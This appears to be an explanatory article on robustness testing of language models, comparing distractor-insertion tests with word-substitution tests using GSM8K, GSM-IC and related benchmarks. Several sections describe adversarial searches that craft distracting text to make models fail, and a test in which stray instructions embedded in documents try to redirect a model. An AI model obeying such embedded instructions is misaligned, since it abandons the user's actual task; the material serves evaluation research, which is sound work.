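# Testing language-model robustness: inserting irrelevant text versus substituting words

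## The two kinds of test and what each holds fixed

A robustness test checks whether a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to answer or continue writing) still gives the right answer after someone alters a question in a way that should make no difference. The tester starts from the original, called the *seed question*, and writes one or more *variants* of it. Each question has an *answer key*, the answer the test counts as correct.

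Most such tests follow one of two designs. An *insertion test* keeps every sentence of the seed question and adds a *distractor*, which is text that should not affect the answer. A *substitution test* replaces words, names, numbers or whole sentences and keeps the length roughly constant. Researchers often report both as "perturbations", although the two designs put different demands on a model and go wrong in different ways.

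### What a single score leaves out

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Each question normally appears in only one wording, so a score of 93% does not show whether the model could solve the same problems in other words or relied on some feature of the text that happens to accompany the right answer. Using questions that the model did not see in training does not rule out the second possibility. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that these held-out questions often contain the same biases as the training data, so accuracy on them can overestimate how well a model will do elsewhere.

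In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) trained three small, special-purpose networks, now long out of date, to solve arithmetic word problems in the ordinary way. They then deleted the question from every test problem, leaving only the story. The best network still produced the expected answer for 77.7% of one collection and 64.4% of another, compared with 88.7% and 82.2% when the question was included. The ordinary scores alone did not reveal that the networks could often produce the expected answer without the question.

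Comparing a seed question with its variants can expose this kind of dependence. If a model solves the seed question but fails a variant that differs in one respect, that difference is the first cause to suspect. A change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, is a *flip*, and testers need to count flips in both directions. *perturber* (2026), which describes a software service for making such edits, gives a case in which substituting easily confused words changed around fifty answers per model but left every model's accuracy about the same, because the losses and accidental gains cancelled out.

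### GSM8K as the source of seed questions

Much of this work draws its seed questions from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, roughly 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Human writers composed the problems and avoided shared templates. Each problem takes two to eight elementary steps, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% contain an error that breaks the problem. This error rate matters more here than in an ordinary benchmark because every variant of a faulty seed question inherits the error.

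GSM8K suits robustness testing because every answer is a single number, which makes scoring exact, and because testers can work out the new answer when they change the numbers in a problem. Current models also do very well on it, so when a model fails on a variant, the difficulty of the original problem is unlikely to be the reason. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) gave OpenAI's o4-mini 100 GSM8K questions in their original wording, and it got 98% right.

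In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) rephrased 500 GSM8K questions to test how much the scores of eight open-weight models depend on wording. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the questions in their original wording, 99.2% in at least one wording, and only 38.2% in every wording. The last figure is harsh because a single wrong answer on any variant counted against the model, and questions had about twenty variants on average across the experiment's three benchmarks. In addition, another language model checked that each rewording kept its answer, and its checks were not compared with human judgment.

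Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, used fewer wordings, with a median of seven to ten per question depending on the benchmark. People who checked a sample agreed with the automatic filter on about 97% of pairs or more. The median model answered between 20% and 24% of GSM8K questions correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. Four models whose GSM8K accuracies were within 2.8 points of one another differed by up to 11.1 points in the share of questions they solved in every wording.

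A model can give different answers to the same text, so Faghih and colleagues also tested whether chance could explain the effect. They gave four models seven wordings of each question and took five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, repeated answers disagreed 6.6% of the time and answers to different wordings 17.2%. Wording therefore has a real effect, but a tester who never repeats the seed question will count some noise as sensitivity to wording.

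### One problem in four versions

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) built the insertion test GSM-IC from GSM8K in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. One GSM-IC problem illustrates the designs: "Jessica is six years older than Claire. In two years ..." Claire is 18 now, so Jessica is 24.

| Version | Change to the text | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Seed question | None | 24 |
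| Distractor inserted | New sentence before the question: "Twenty years ago, the age of Claire's father is 3 times of Jessica's age." | 24 |
| Near-synonym swapped in | "now" becomes "currently" | 24 |
| Number replaced | "six" becomes "nine" | 27 |

The distractor comes from GSM-IC, and the other two changes are illustrations. All three keep the same solution method, which is to find Claire's present age and then add the difference.

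To define the designs, write *x* for the seed question, M(*x*) for the model's answer to it and k(*x*) for the answer key.

- **Insertion.** The tester picks a distractor *d* for which k(*x* + *d*) = k(*x*). The model passes if M(*x* + *d*) = M(*x*). The plus sign means that *d* goes somewhere in the text, which need not be the end.
- **Synonym swap.** The tester picks a swap *s* for which k(*s*(*x*)) = k(*x*). The model passes if M(*s*(*x*)) = M(*x*).
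- **Number replacement.** The tester picks a replacement *r* and computes a new key. The model passes if M(*r*(*x*)) = k(*r*(*x*)), which will usually differ from k(*x*).

In the Jessica problem, the correct answer for any numbers is *b* − *c* + *a*, where *a* is the age gap, *b* is Claire's future age and *c* is the number of years until she reaches it. The answer is 20 − 2 + 6 = 24 for the seed question and 20 − 2 + 9 = 27 for the version with "nine".

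Insertion and synonym swaps both assume *answer preservation*, meaning that a careful reader would give the same correct answer to the variant as to the seed question. Ribeiro and colleagues call a check of this type an invariance test, an idea they took from software engineering. They note that it works even without an answer key, because it only compares two outputs of the same model. However, a model can pass by giving the same wrong answer twice. A model that fails to subtract the two years, for example, will answer 26 to both the seed question and the variant. Testers therefore generally score variants against the key, or look only at seed questions that the model answered correctly.

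Replacing a number deliberately changes the correct answer. This makes it similar to the edits in contrast sets, which *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes as groups of small edits that typically change the correct answer. A model fails this kind of test if it keeps its original answer. For example, a model that has memorised the Jessica problem and always answers 24 will pass the synonym swap but fail when "six" becomes "nine".

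### What each design can find out

An insertion test can show whether a model can tell what matters. It keeps everything the model needs and adds an irrelevant detail, such as the father's age, that the model has to ignore. A synonym swap replaces a word and adds nothing to ignore, so it can show whether the model's success depends on particular words.

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of failure. A model is *oversensitive* if its answer changes when the meaning of the input has not, which a paraphrase would reveal. It is *overstable* if it misses a difference that matters. The paper's distractors test for overstability, in this case the inability to tell a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it.

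A model can handle one kind of change well and the other badly, so using only one test can give the wrong ranking of models' weaknesses. Golsefid applied both kinds of change to the same 100 GSM8K questions and scored models by their share of correct answers, giving more weight to heavily altered variants. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, with a baseline of 0.89, scored 0.87 on paraphrases and 0.68 on variants with irrelevant sentences. Microsoft's small phi4-mini, with a baseline of 0.72, scored 0.73 with irrelevant sentences and 0.47 when the wording contained misspellings and similar noise.

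In substitution tests, models seem more sensitive to changes in words than in grammar. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports that word-level changes lowered models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by an average of 7.72 percentage points, while changes to sentence structure lowered them by 1.64.

### What else changes by accident

These results are easy to read too quickly, because neither design changes only what the tester has in mind.

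A distractor makes the text longer and, depending on where it is placed, can separate sentences that belong together. In the Jessica problem, it comes between Claire's age and the question. Jia and Liang put theirs at the end of the paragraph, partly because a sentence in the middle may break the link between a pronoun and the person it refers to. In arithmetic problems, the distractor usually adds numbers that the model could use by mistake.

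Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, used controls to separate the effects of length, a stray number, and apparent relevance. For each distractor, they wrote a filler clause of the same length that contained the same number but had no apparent bearing on the calculation, and another filler with no number. Llama-3.3-70B, working step by step, solved 95.0% of the problems with no addition, 94.1% with number-free filler, 89.8% with filler that contained a number, and 78.0% with the distractor. Length therefore accounts for about one point of the 17-point loss, the stray number for about four, and the sentence's apparent relevance for the remaining twelve. Two smaller models showed the same order. Without these controls, an insertion test would have attributed all 17 points to distraction, which would have been mostly right for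 this model.

Substitution has its own side effects:

- **Word rarity.** A near-synonym is often less common than the word it replaces. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, show an automatic method turning "Great character interaction" in a film review into "Gargantuan character interaction".
- **Fluency.** A swap can damage the grammar. Put "elder" for "older" in the Jessica problem and she becomes "six years elder than Claire", which a reader understands but nobody would write.
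- **Tokens.** A model reads text as tokens, pieces that may be a whole common word or a fragment of a rare one. A swap that a reader barely notices can reach the model as quite a different sequence.

Substituting numbers can also change their size, and numbers with more digits can mean more tokens and harder arithmetic. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-examined GSM-Symbolic, a test set other researchers had made by replacing the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K questions. They found that the new numbers tended to be larger than the old ones. Of 20 open-weight models, only 8 showed a statistically significant change between the original questions and the variants, and half of those 8 changes were no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the size of the numbers. In these models, at least part of the apparent dependence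 on familiar problems was difficulty with larger numbers.

Substituting words can also change a question's length. Thakur and colleagues found that answers flipped from right to wrong least often when a rewording kept the question's length, and more often when it made the question shorter or longer. This is slightly at odds with the finding that length alone lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by only one point, but a rewording that changes the length probably changes much else too.

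### Attacks and fixed test sets

A tester also has to decide whether the variants will depend on the model under test, and either design can go either way.

An *attack* searches for a variant of an input that makes a particular model answer wrongly. Morris and colleagues define it by a goal and a list of constraints. Given a model F and an input *x* that F gets right, the attack looks for an altered input *x*′ that meets the goal G(F, *x*′), normally a wrong answer, and satisfies every constraint C₁(*x*, *x*′), …, Cₙ(*x*, *x*′). The constraints may require that *x*′ keep the meaning of *x*, be grammatical, differ from *x* by only a few characters, or not make a reader suspect tampering. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of correctly answered seed questions for which the search finds a variant that the model gets wrong.

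A *fixed test set* is a set of variants that its makers write once and give unchanged to every model. It measures how often a model fails on variants of that type and allows a fair comparison between models. A successful attack shows that a search can find a variant on which the model fails. Two models under attack generally face different variants, and a longer search will find more failures in both.

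Jia and Liang ran an insertion test both ways on 1,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Human checkers had approved up to five distractors for each question. One procedure tried them all on the model and kept whichever produced the worst answer, and the other picked one at random. The strongest of their four main systems had an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 80.0 on the original questions, 46.9 with a random distractor and 34.2 with the worst one. Those 2017 system scores are outdated, but the human results are still informative. People scored 92.6 on the originals, 89.2 with a random distractor and 79.5 with the worst of up to five. Most of the drop from 89.2 to 79.5 had little to do with distraction. Answering up to five times gives people more chances to make a mistake, and the worst-case score keeps only their worst answer. Phi-4's 38.2% partly reflects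 the same effect, even though its variants came from a fixed set.

A fixed test set can become an attack on a particular model if its writers watch that model's answers as they work. Gardner and colleagues advise against this because the variants will then reflect that model's quirks. They also point out that either approach can reveal a failure but cannot confirm that none exists, since nobody can write out every variant of a question.

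Shi and colleagues distinguished alterations made without regard to the model from adversarial examples aimed at individual models. GSM-IC is of the first kind, because it is a fixed set of problems. They also contrasted it with two earlier collections of arithmetic problems that paraphrased or rewrote sentences. These were SVAMP, by Patel and colleagues, and the problems in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Math Word Problem Solvers* (2021), which reordered questions and paraphrased sentences. They argued that such changes may alter a problem's meaning, whereas GSM-IC keeps every original sentence and adds one that does not affect the answer.

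The contrast is fair as a point about method but slightly overstated as history. Jia and Liang had inserted distractors six years earlier, and SVAMP had already included irrelevant information in 281 of its 1,000 problems, often alongside other changes. When a model fails on a rewritten problem, the tester must first rule out that the rewriting changed the answer, and any altered sentence could have changed it. If the original sentences are all kept and one is added, the tester has to check only the new sentence.

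## Building a test by inserting irrelevant text

To build an insertion test, the tester chooses seed questions, writes distractors, decides where to put them, and adds controls that show what caused any drop in performance. Writing the distractors takes the most care, because a sentence unrelated to the question is easy to ignore, but one too closely related may answer the question.

### Writing a sentence that resembles the question

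Jia and Liang worked out a recipe for this in 2017. Their questions about Wikipedia paragraphs came from SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 in which every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the recipe runs as follows:

1. Change the question's meaning. A program swaps nouns and adjectives for antonyms, and names and numbers for similar ones, so "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
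2. Pick a false answer of the same type as the true one. The researchers sorted answers into 26 types and gave each type a stock reply, in this case "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement. About 50 grammar rules produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have people repair the result. Five crowdworkers each edit the sentence, and three others throw out versions that are ungrammatical or conflict with the correct answer.

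Changing the question's meaning usually keeps the original answer correct, because a statement about NBC's foreign distribution doesn't change the facts about ABC. But among 100 variants that had caused one system to answer incorrectly, the researchers found one in which the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", so the distractor still contradicted the correct answer.

Sixteen reading systems averaged an F1 score of 75.4 on the seed questions. The average fell to 36.4 with the most damaging distractor for each question and to 46.6 with a random one. The researchers also took the questions that their four main systems had answered correctly before the insertion but incorrectly after it, and checked where the new answers came from. In 96.6% of cases, the system had copied its answer from the inserted sentence. For people who made mistakes, the figure was 27.3%. This check is still worth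 using because it ties the systems' errors to the distractor much more firmly than a lower score does.

### Choosing the seed questions

If a model cannot solve the seed question, its wrong answer to a variant is little evidence of distraction. For GSM-IC, Shi and colleagues took 1,000 problems from GSM8K's training set and chose 100 that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. Sixty of the 100 need only two steps.

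That rule still left large differences between methods. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a model from 2022, solved 95.0% of the 100 seed questions with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains an example worked out step by step. It solved 44.0% when the prompt had no example and only told it to think step by step. On the variants, the scores fell to 72.4% and 29.0%. Chain-of-thought prompting lost more points but kept a larger share of its original score, 76.2% compared with 65.9%. For that reason, Shi and colleagues reported this share alongside the raw accuracy. A tester could instead choose seed questions separately for each model and prompt, but the models would then be tested on different questions.

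Selecting only seed questions that the model answers correctly can also make accuracy appear to drop when the inserted text has no effect. A model that solves a seed question half the time will sometimes solve it during selection and then fail on the variant by chance. Asking each seed question several times and keeping only those that the model always solves makes this less likely.

### Topic, names and numbers

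GSM-IC's distractors come from sentence templates with blanks for a person and a number. Shi and colleagues varied the topic of the sentence, whether the person was connected to someone in the problem, and whether the number was within a factor of ten of one in the problem or its solution. Combining these choices across the 100 seed questions gave 58,052 variants. They checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and did not change the answers. They then scored models on a sample of 4,000 variants.

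One seed question is how many more tickets a girl called Jeanne needs for three fairground rides. The table gives examples of each choice for this problem. The accuracies are for code-davinci-002 with chain-of-thought prompting, measured over the whole sample.

| What varies | Harder choice | Accuracy | Easier choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | A daily ride to the bus station | 63.1% | A shoe size | 80.7% |
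| Person | Jeanne's father | 68.3% | Ada | 76.6% |
| Number | 5 | 70.2% | 5000 | 74.6% |

Topic matters most, with a gap of 17.6 points between on-topic and off-topic sentences. But even off-topic sentences, such as a remark about shoes, lower this model's accuracy by about 14 points from its 95.0% on the seed questions.

The errors took more than one form. In another problem, Maria uses a bar of soap every two months, each bar costs $8, and the question is how much she spends in a year. The correct answer is $48. The irrelevant sentence added to this problem was about a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months. With one prompting method, the model used the ten months in its calculation and answered $960. With chain-of-thought prompting, it did not use the ten months, but it also did not account for a bar lasting two months, and answered $96. A tester who looks only for the distractor's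 number in the working would miss the second error.

Most GSM-IC templates contain a number, so the test cannot show how much harm an irrelevant sentence does when it has no number. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared irrelevant sentences with and without numbers on GSM8K, adding anywhere from one sentence to twice as many as the original problem had.

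| Model | Seed questions | One sentence, no number | One sentence, with number | Double the original count, no numbers | Double the original count, with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 97.4% | 97.0% | 95.7% | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2% | 96.5% | 95.2% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1% | 94.0% | 84.5% | 90.2% | 67.3% |

Adding one irrelevant sentence barely changed the scores of the large commercial models of 2025, and even the largest insertion lowered them by three or four points. The small mathematics model started almost as high but lost 27 points. On AIME25, a set of much harder competition problems, the largest insertion lowered o3's score from 88.7% to 84.7% when the added text had no numbers, and to 80.7% when it did.

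This comparison doesn't establish that numbers caused the loss, because the sentences in the two conditions also came from different sources. Those with numbers came from other GSM8K problems, while those without were 20 general facts that the researchers produced with GPT-4's help. A sentence from another word problem reads like part of a word problem whether or not it contains a number. The paper illustrates its method with a much better-matched pair, "He keeps running to exercise" and "He runs 60 meters each sprint", which differ in little except the number. A test made of such pairs would show whether numbers cause the loss. The filler clauses that Qu and Gomes wrote come closer to this, and in their results the number accounted for less of the loss than the sentence's apparent relevance did.

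### Distractors from a graph of the problem

Templates give a tester limited control over how a distractor relates to the rest of the problem. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a test that generates each problem from a graph. Each point in the graph is a quantity, and an arrow runs from one quantity to another if the second depends on the first. A program picks a chain of quantities that leads to the answer, adds distractor quantities, and then turns the whole graph into sentences.

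For example, an arts campus has three supermarkets of one chain, and a science park has one more market than that, so the answer for the science park is four. The program can add, as a distractor, that the arts campus has two more seafood shops than the science park has markets. Distractors can use quantities from the solution but never feed into it, so adding any number of them leaves the answer key unchanged, and nobody has to check each sentence by hand. However, the resulting prose is stilted and full of near-identical sentences about shops on campuses.

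Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with two to five steps and one to fifteen distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. On five-step problems, increasing the number of distractors from one to fifteen lowered Grok-3-Beta's accuracy from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%.

These figures measure step accuracy, which counts a solution only if every equation in it is correct and uses quantities that the solution has already defined. A separate score requires the model to use every necessary quantity and no others. The share of correct final answers, which is a different measure, stayed relatively high. The problems also use arithmetic modulo 5, in which 4 × 4 equals 1, and this gives models another way to make mistakes. A model that scored 26% with a single distractor probably had difficulties besides the irrelevant text.

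The researchers also fitted a formula in which the error rate grows in proportion to *m*^δ, where *m* is the number of distractors and δ measures sensitivity to them. For Grok-3-Beta, they report that δ rises from about 0.11 for two-step problems to 0.49 for five-step ones. The second value is hard to reconcile with the scores above, because an increase in errors from 57% to 81% as *m* goes from 1 to 15 implies a δ of only about 0.13. The plotted trend, in which distractors do more harm in longer problems, seems more reliable than the fitted values.

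### Letting a search choose the distractor

A tester can turn the insertion test into an attack by trying many distractors and keeping those that work, instead of deciding in advance what should distract the model. Jia and Liang tried an extreme version in which a program assembled ten words, ignoring grammar, by repeatedly swapping in whichever word most lowered the system's expected score. Average F1 for their four main systems fell from 75.7 to 6.7. Most of this drop did not carry over to other systems. One set of gibberish reduced the targeted system's F1 to 2.7, but two systems of a different design still scored 48.8 and 51.1 on it.

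Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Focus*, use language models to search for fluent distracting text, an approach they later called adaptive distraction. A helper model receives a multiple-choice question with its correct and incorrect options. For each incorrect option, it writes an addition to the question meant to steer the target model towards that option. The method limits the length of the additions and uses a language model to discard any that change the question's meaning. The target model then answers each remaining version of the question several times.

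If the target never answers correctly, the search saves the variant. Otherwise it assigns the variant a value V and works next on whichever has the highest:

V = e^(α/*r*) × depth^(−γ)

Here *r* is the share of correct answers, depth is the number of rounds of additions made to the variant, and the researchers set α to 2 and γ to 1. A first-round variant that the target gets right half the time has a value of e⁴, or about 55. If the target always gets it right, the value is e², or about 7. The search therefore keeps adding text to variants that the target already gets wrong some of the time, and it favours variants with fewer additions.

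In a comparison on sampled questions, distractors found by search lowered the average accuracy of seven models from 84.3% to 32.3%. GPT-4o fell from 94.0% to 39.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 87.9% to 49.5%. Huang and colleagues also tested questions that a model had lengthened without changing their meaning, and accuracy was 75.7%. When a model wrote distractors from a single prompt, without search, accuracy was 77.4%. These distractors did no more harm than extra length, so most of the fall came from searching.

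Two details of the procedure lower the score further. A trained classifier can first remove questions that look hard to disrupt, which raised the search's success rate from 59% to 82%. The published algorithm also saves any seed question that the target model never answers correctly in its original form, although no distractor caused that failure. If the meaning check worked, the results are good evidence that damaging distractors exist for most of these questions. But like the results of any attack, they do not measure how often ordinary irrelevant text would mislead the same models.

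### Documents, chat histories and stray instructions

When people use language models at work, the irrelevant text they supply is more likely to be a document that a search tool returned by mistake, or the earlier part of a conversation, than a sentence about a neighbour's shampoo, which they would rarely paste in. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added such material to 11 existing test sets. They drew random documents from one public collection and random conversations from another, and had a language model write a third kind of distractor to fit each question. After filtering out 2.7% of the data, they had 2,766 examples for each condition.

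Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show how much the task matters:

| Test set | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Written for the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| MuSiQue (questions that combine several documents) | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| TauBench retail (customer service with software tools) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
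| Average of all 11 | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |

In mathematics, the kind of distractor made little difference. On MuSiQue, random distractors lowered scores by about two points and tailored ones by 50. A passage written to fit a question about documents can easily make a false claim about the fact the question asks for, in which case the test partly measures which source the model believes. The filtering step removed distractors that might help the model, but this does not establish that the remaining ones left every correct answer unchanged.

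Lee and colleagues report losses of up to about 80%, in large part because they averaged scores with the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3, largely because one of the 11 scores dropped to 0.8. The ordinary average of the same scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, which is still a severe loss of about 45%.

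Irrelevant text can also look like a command. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, built a test called DistractionIF using the kind of notes that people and software leave in documents, such as "Output as JSON". The model receives one real instruction, for example to translate a text, and the text contains three of these notes. The model should translate the notes along with everything else, without obeying them. The researchers drew the notes from a list of more than 40 types and had a model rewrite them as casual remarks so they would blend in.

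A response passes only if it carries out the task, resists all three fragments and has the right format. GPT-4o judged each response against a list of criteria for that example. The researchers checked every list by hand and corrected about 2% of the examples. They also audited 200 of GPT-4o's judgments for each model in a representative subset.

Larger models did worse. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, answering without extended reasoning, the pass rate fell from 66.0% for the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) to 37.6% for the largest (235 billion). Su and colleagues suggest that a larger model is more likely to look for structure in a document and treat part of it as a request. Extended reasoning lowered the scores of the small and medium Qwen3 models of conventional design but raised those of three models that activate only part of their network for each token, including the largest. Sun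 and colleagues found the reverse pattern for model size when they added stray sentences to arithmetic problems, which affected small models most. A model's resistance to irrelevant facts is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to irrelevant instructions, and a tester who cares about both has to insert both.

### Where the distractor goes

The position of a distractor affects the score, and a fixed position can invalidate a test once developers train models on similar data. Jia and Liang retrained one system on paragraphs with distractors at the end, and its F1 score on their test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the distractors to the start of the paragraph and changed the stock false answers, the retrained system scored 39.2. It seems to have learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a few familiar wrong answers.

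Placement also determines how far apart the useful sentences are. In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) wrote true-or-false questions that require two facts and surrounded the facts with irrelevant text. They put the two facts together at the start, in the middle or at the end, or scattered them at random. Most of the five models did better when the facts were next to each other, and accuracy was often highest when both came last, just before the question.

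Another problem is that a distractor placed after the question can look like part of it. Sun and colleagues inserted sentences at random positions, and in one of their examples, a payment plan and a list of friends who own paintball guns follow a question about how many ruined castles in Scotland are unmanned. OpenAI's o3 correctly worked out that there are 44 such castles, then added up the payment plan and counted the guns. A person might well do the same, since nothing marks the end of the question. GSM-IC avoids this by putting every distractor immediately before the question. A tester who wants variety can use several positions within the story, keep the question last, and report the scores for each position separately.

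### Warnings and majority votes

The rest of the prompt can change the result as much as the choice of distractor. Shi and colleagues added an instruction to solve grade-school problems and to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information", which raised code-davinci-002's accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. The instruction had no significant effect without the part about irrelevant information. Replacing the worked example with one that contained a distractor also raised accuracy, to 76.8%.

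Taking a majority vote over 20 answers helped more, raising accuracy on the variants to 88.1%, compared with 96.0% on the seed questions under the same voting. For 99.7% of the variants, at least one of the 20 answers was correct, so the distractors made the right answer less likely but rarely prevented the model from producing it.

Warnings have helped less against stronger distractors. Huang and colleagues told seven models to concentrate on the essential part of the question, and accuracy on their searched variants changed by −1.3 to +2.6 points. A warning also changes what the test measures, because the model no longer has to detect unprompted that some of the text is irrelevant, so scores with and without a warning are best treated as results from two different tests.

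### Separating length from distraction

The comparison that Qu and Gomes made with filler clauses works for a distractor of any length, as long as the neutral filler is equally long and goes in the same place. Write A for accuracy, *x* for the seed question, *d* for the distractor and *f* for the filler:

A(*x*) − A(*x* + *d*) = [A(*x*) − A(*x* + *f*)] + [A(*x* + *f*) − A(*x* + *d*)]

The first bracket is the drop in performance caused by the added length, and the second is the drop caused by what the distractor says. A single sentence of filler is easy to write, but for thousands of words it is much less obvious what counts as neutral.

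Levy and colleagues tried three kinds of padding: repeated copies of the two useful facts, paragraphs from other questions in the same test, and passages from books. As the text grew from about 250 tokens to 3,000, the average accuracy of five models from 2023 fell from 92% to 68%. Accuracy fell even when the padding only repeated the useful facts, so that there was no irrelevant text to search through. Book passages generally did more harm than the paragraphs from other questions, which resembled the useful ones. This is the opposite of the GSM-IC result, where on-topic sentences did more harm. One likely reason is that Levy and colleagues removed any paragraph mentioning the people or things in the question, so the similar paragraphs contained nothing a model could mistake for evidence.

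Du and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, went further and tried to remove the filler's content altogether. They first used blank space, then masked the filler so that the model could not use those tokens but still counted them in the distance between the evidence and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, performance still fell by at least 7.9% for both models tested, one from the Llama 3 family and one from Mistral. On HumanEval, a programming test, the Llama model's performance fell by 50% with masking but only 19.4% with blank space, which is strange because the model could use the blank space but not the masked tokens.

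Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, suggests that when filler is masked, the long gap left in the position numbering may be what lowers accuracy, because such a gap does not occur in training. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of text and asked for the code. At the greatest length, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time with neutral text left visible, but only 48% to 54% of the time with the same text masked. Blank space is also a poor control. On 4,096-token versions of MMLU questions, the model scored 36.0% with blank space, compared with 57.5% with neutral text and 59.1% with no filler. Liu recommends that anyone making a claim about length include a control with visible, neutral text in the same positions.

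Liu also replaced the neutral text with statements in the same form as the evidence, and accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. But many of the added statements gave a different code for the same river, so even a careful reader could not have known which code was right. These variants therefore fail the requirement of answer preservation, and the drop is not clear evidence of distraction. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens where no statement contradicted the evidence, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100%.

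Testers can also start with a long text and remove irrelevant material. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) warns that cutting the middle of a document often removes evidence too, which makes shorter texts look harder. Removing only distractors, until a quarter of the text remained, raised the score of Anthropic's small model Haiku from 0.196 to 0.279 on BABILong, which hides facts in long passages. Larger models, including GPT-5.5, were already at their ceiling. Haiku's gain could come from the shorter text, the fewer distractors, or both. Replacing the distractors with neutral filler of the same length would separate the two effects.

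Finding a fact in a text takes very little reasoning, so Liu's result does not show that length is harmless in harder tasks. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before each of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. All five models they tested lost accuracy and wrote less reasoning before answering.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
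|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

The size of the loss depends on the model and the subject. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3% to 57.6%, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview stayed at 89.6% even though its reasoning became shorter. For two models examined more closely, most of the loss was on problems of medium or high difficulty, so an insertion test built only from GSM8K's easier questions could easily miss it.

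In the reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues read, the model briefly noted that the Shakespeare was irrelevant and went on to the problem, but it checked its work less. The researchers took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B, cut off the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without the added text, and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in front of the problem. Filler that is neutral in meaning can therefore change how a reasoning model works, so a tester should record the length of the reasoning for the seed question, the filler version and the distractor version.

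## Checking that an inserted sentence leaves the answer unchanged

Shi and colleagues kept every sentence of the seed question partly so that the answer key would stay correct. This does not guarantee a correct key, because a reader works out the answer from the whole text, including the added sentence. That sentence can change a quantity, contradict the problem, or lead a reasonable reader to think it was meant to affect the answer.

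All of these can happen to the Jessica problem, whose answer key is 24. If the tester adds that Claire's parents have just found out she is a year older than everyone thought, a careful reader will answer 25. Adding that Jessica's twin brother is 30 leaves the problem with no correct answer. Adding that Jessica's birthday is 29 February doesn't change her age, but a reader who knows the riddle about leap-year birthdays may answer 6.

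### Checking the arithmetic

Writing the problem as equations will expose an altered quantity or a contradiction. Let J, C and F be the present ages of Jessica, Claire and Claire's father. With GSM-IC's distractor about the father, the problem becomes:

- C + 2 = 20
- J = C + 6
- F − 20 = 3(J − 20)

The equations from the seed question give C = 18 and J = 24. The distractor adds the last equation, which only determines F, and F appears nowhere else. The correct answer therefore stays the same, as it always does in the graph-based problems of Yang and colleagues.

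The tester should also solve for the new quantity, because the result may be absurd. Twenty years ago Jessica was 4, so Claire's father was 12. He is therefore 32 now and was 14 when Claire was born, two years after the time the distractor describes. This is possible and doesn't contradict the problem, but a careful reader may wonder whether they have misread something.
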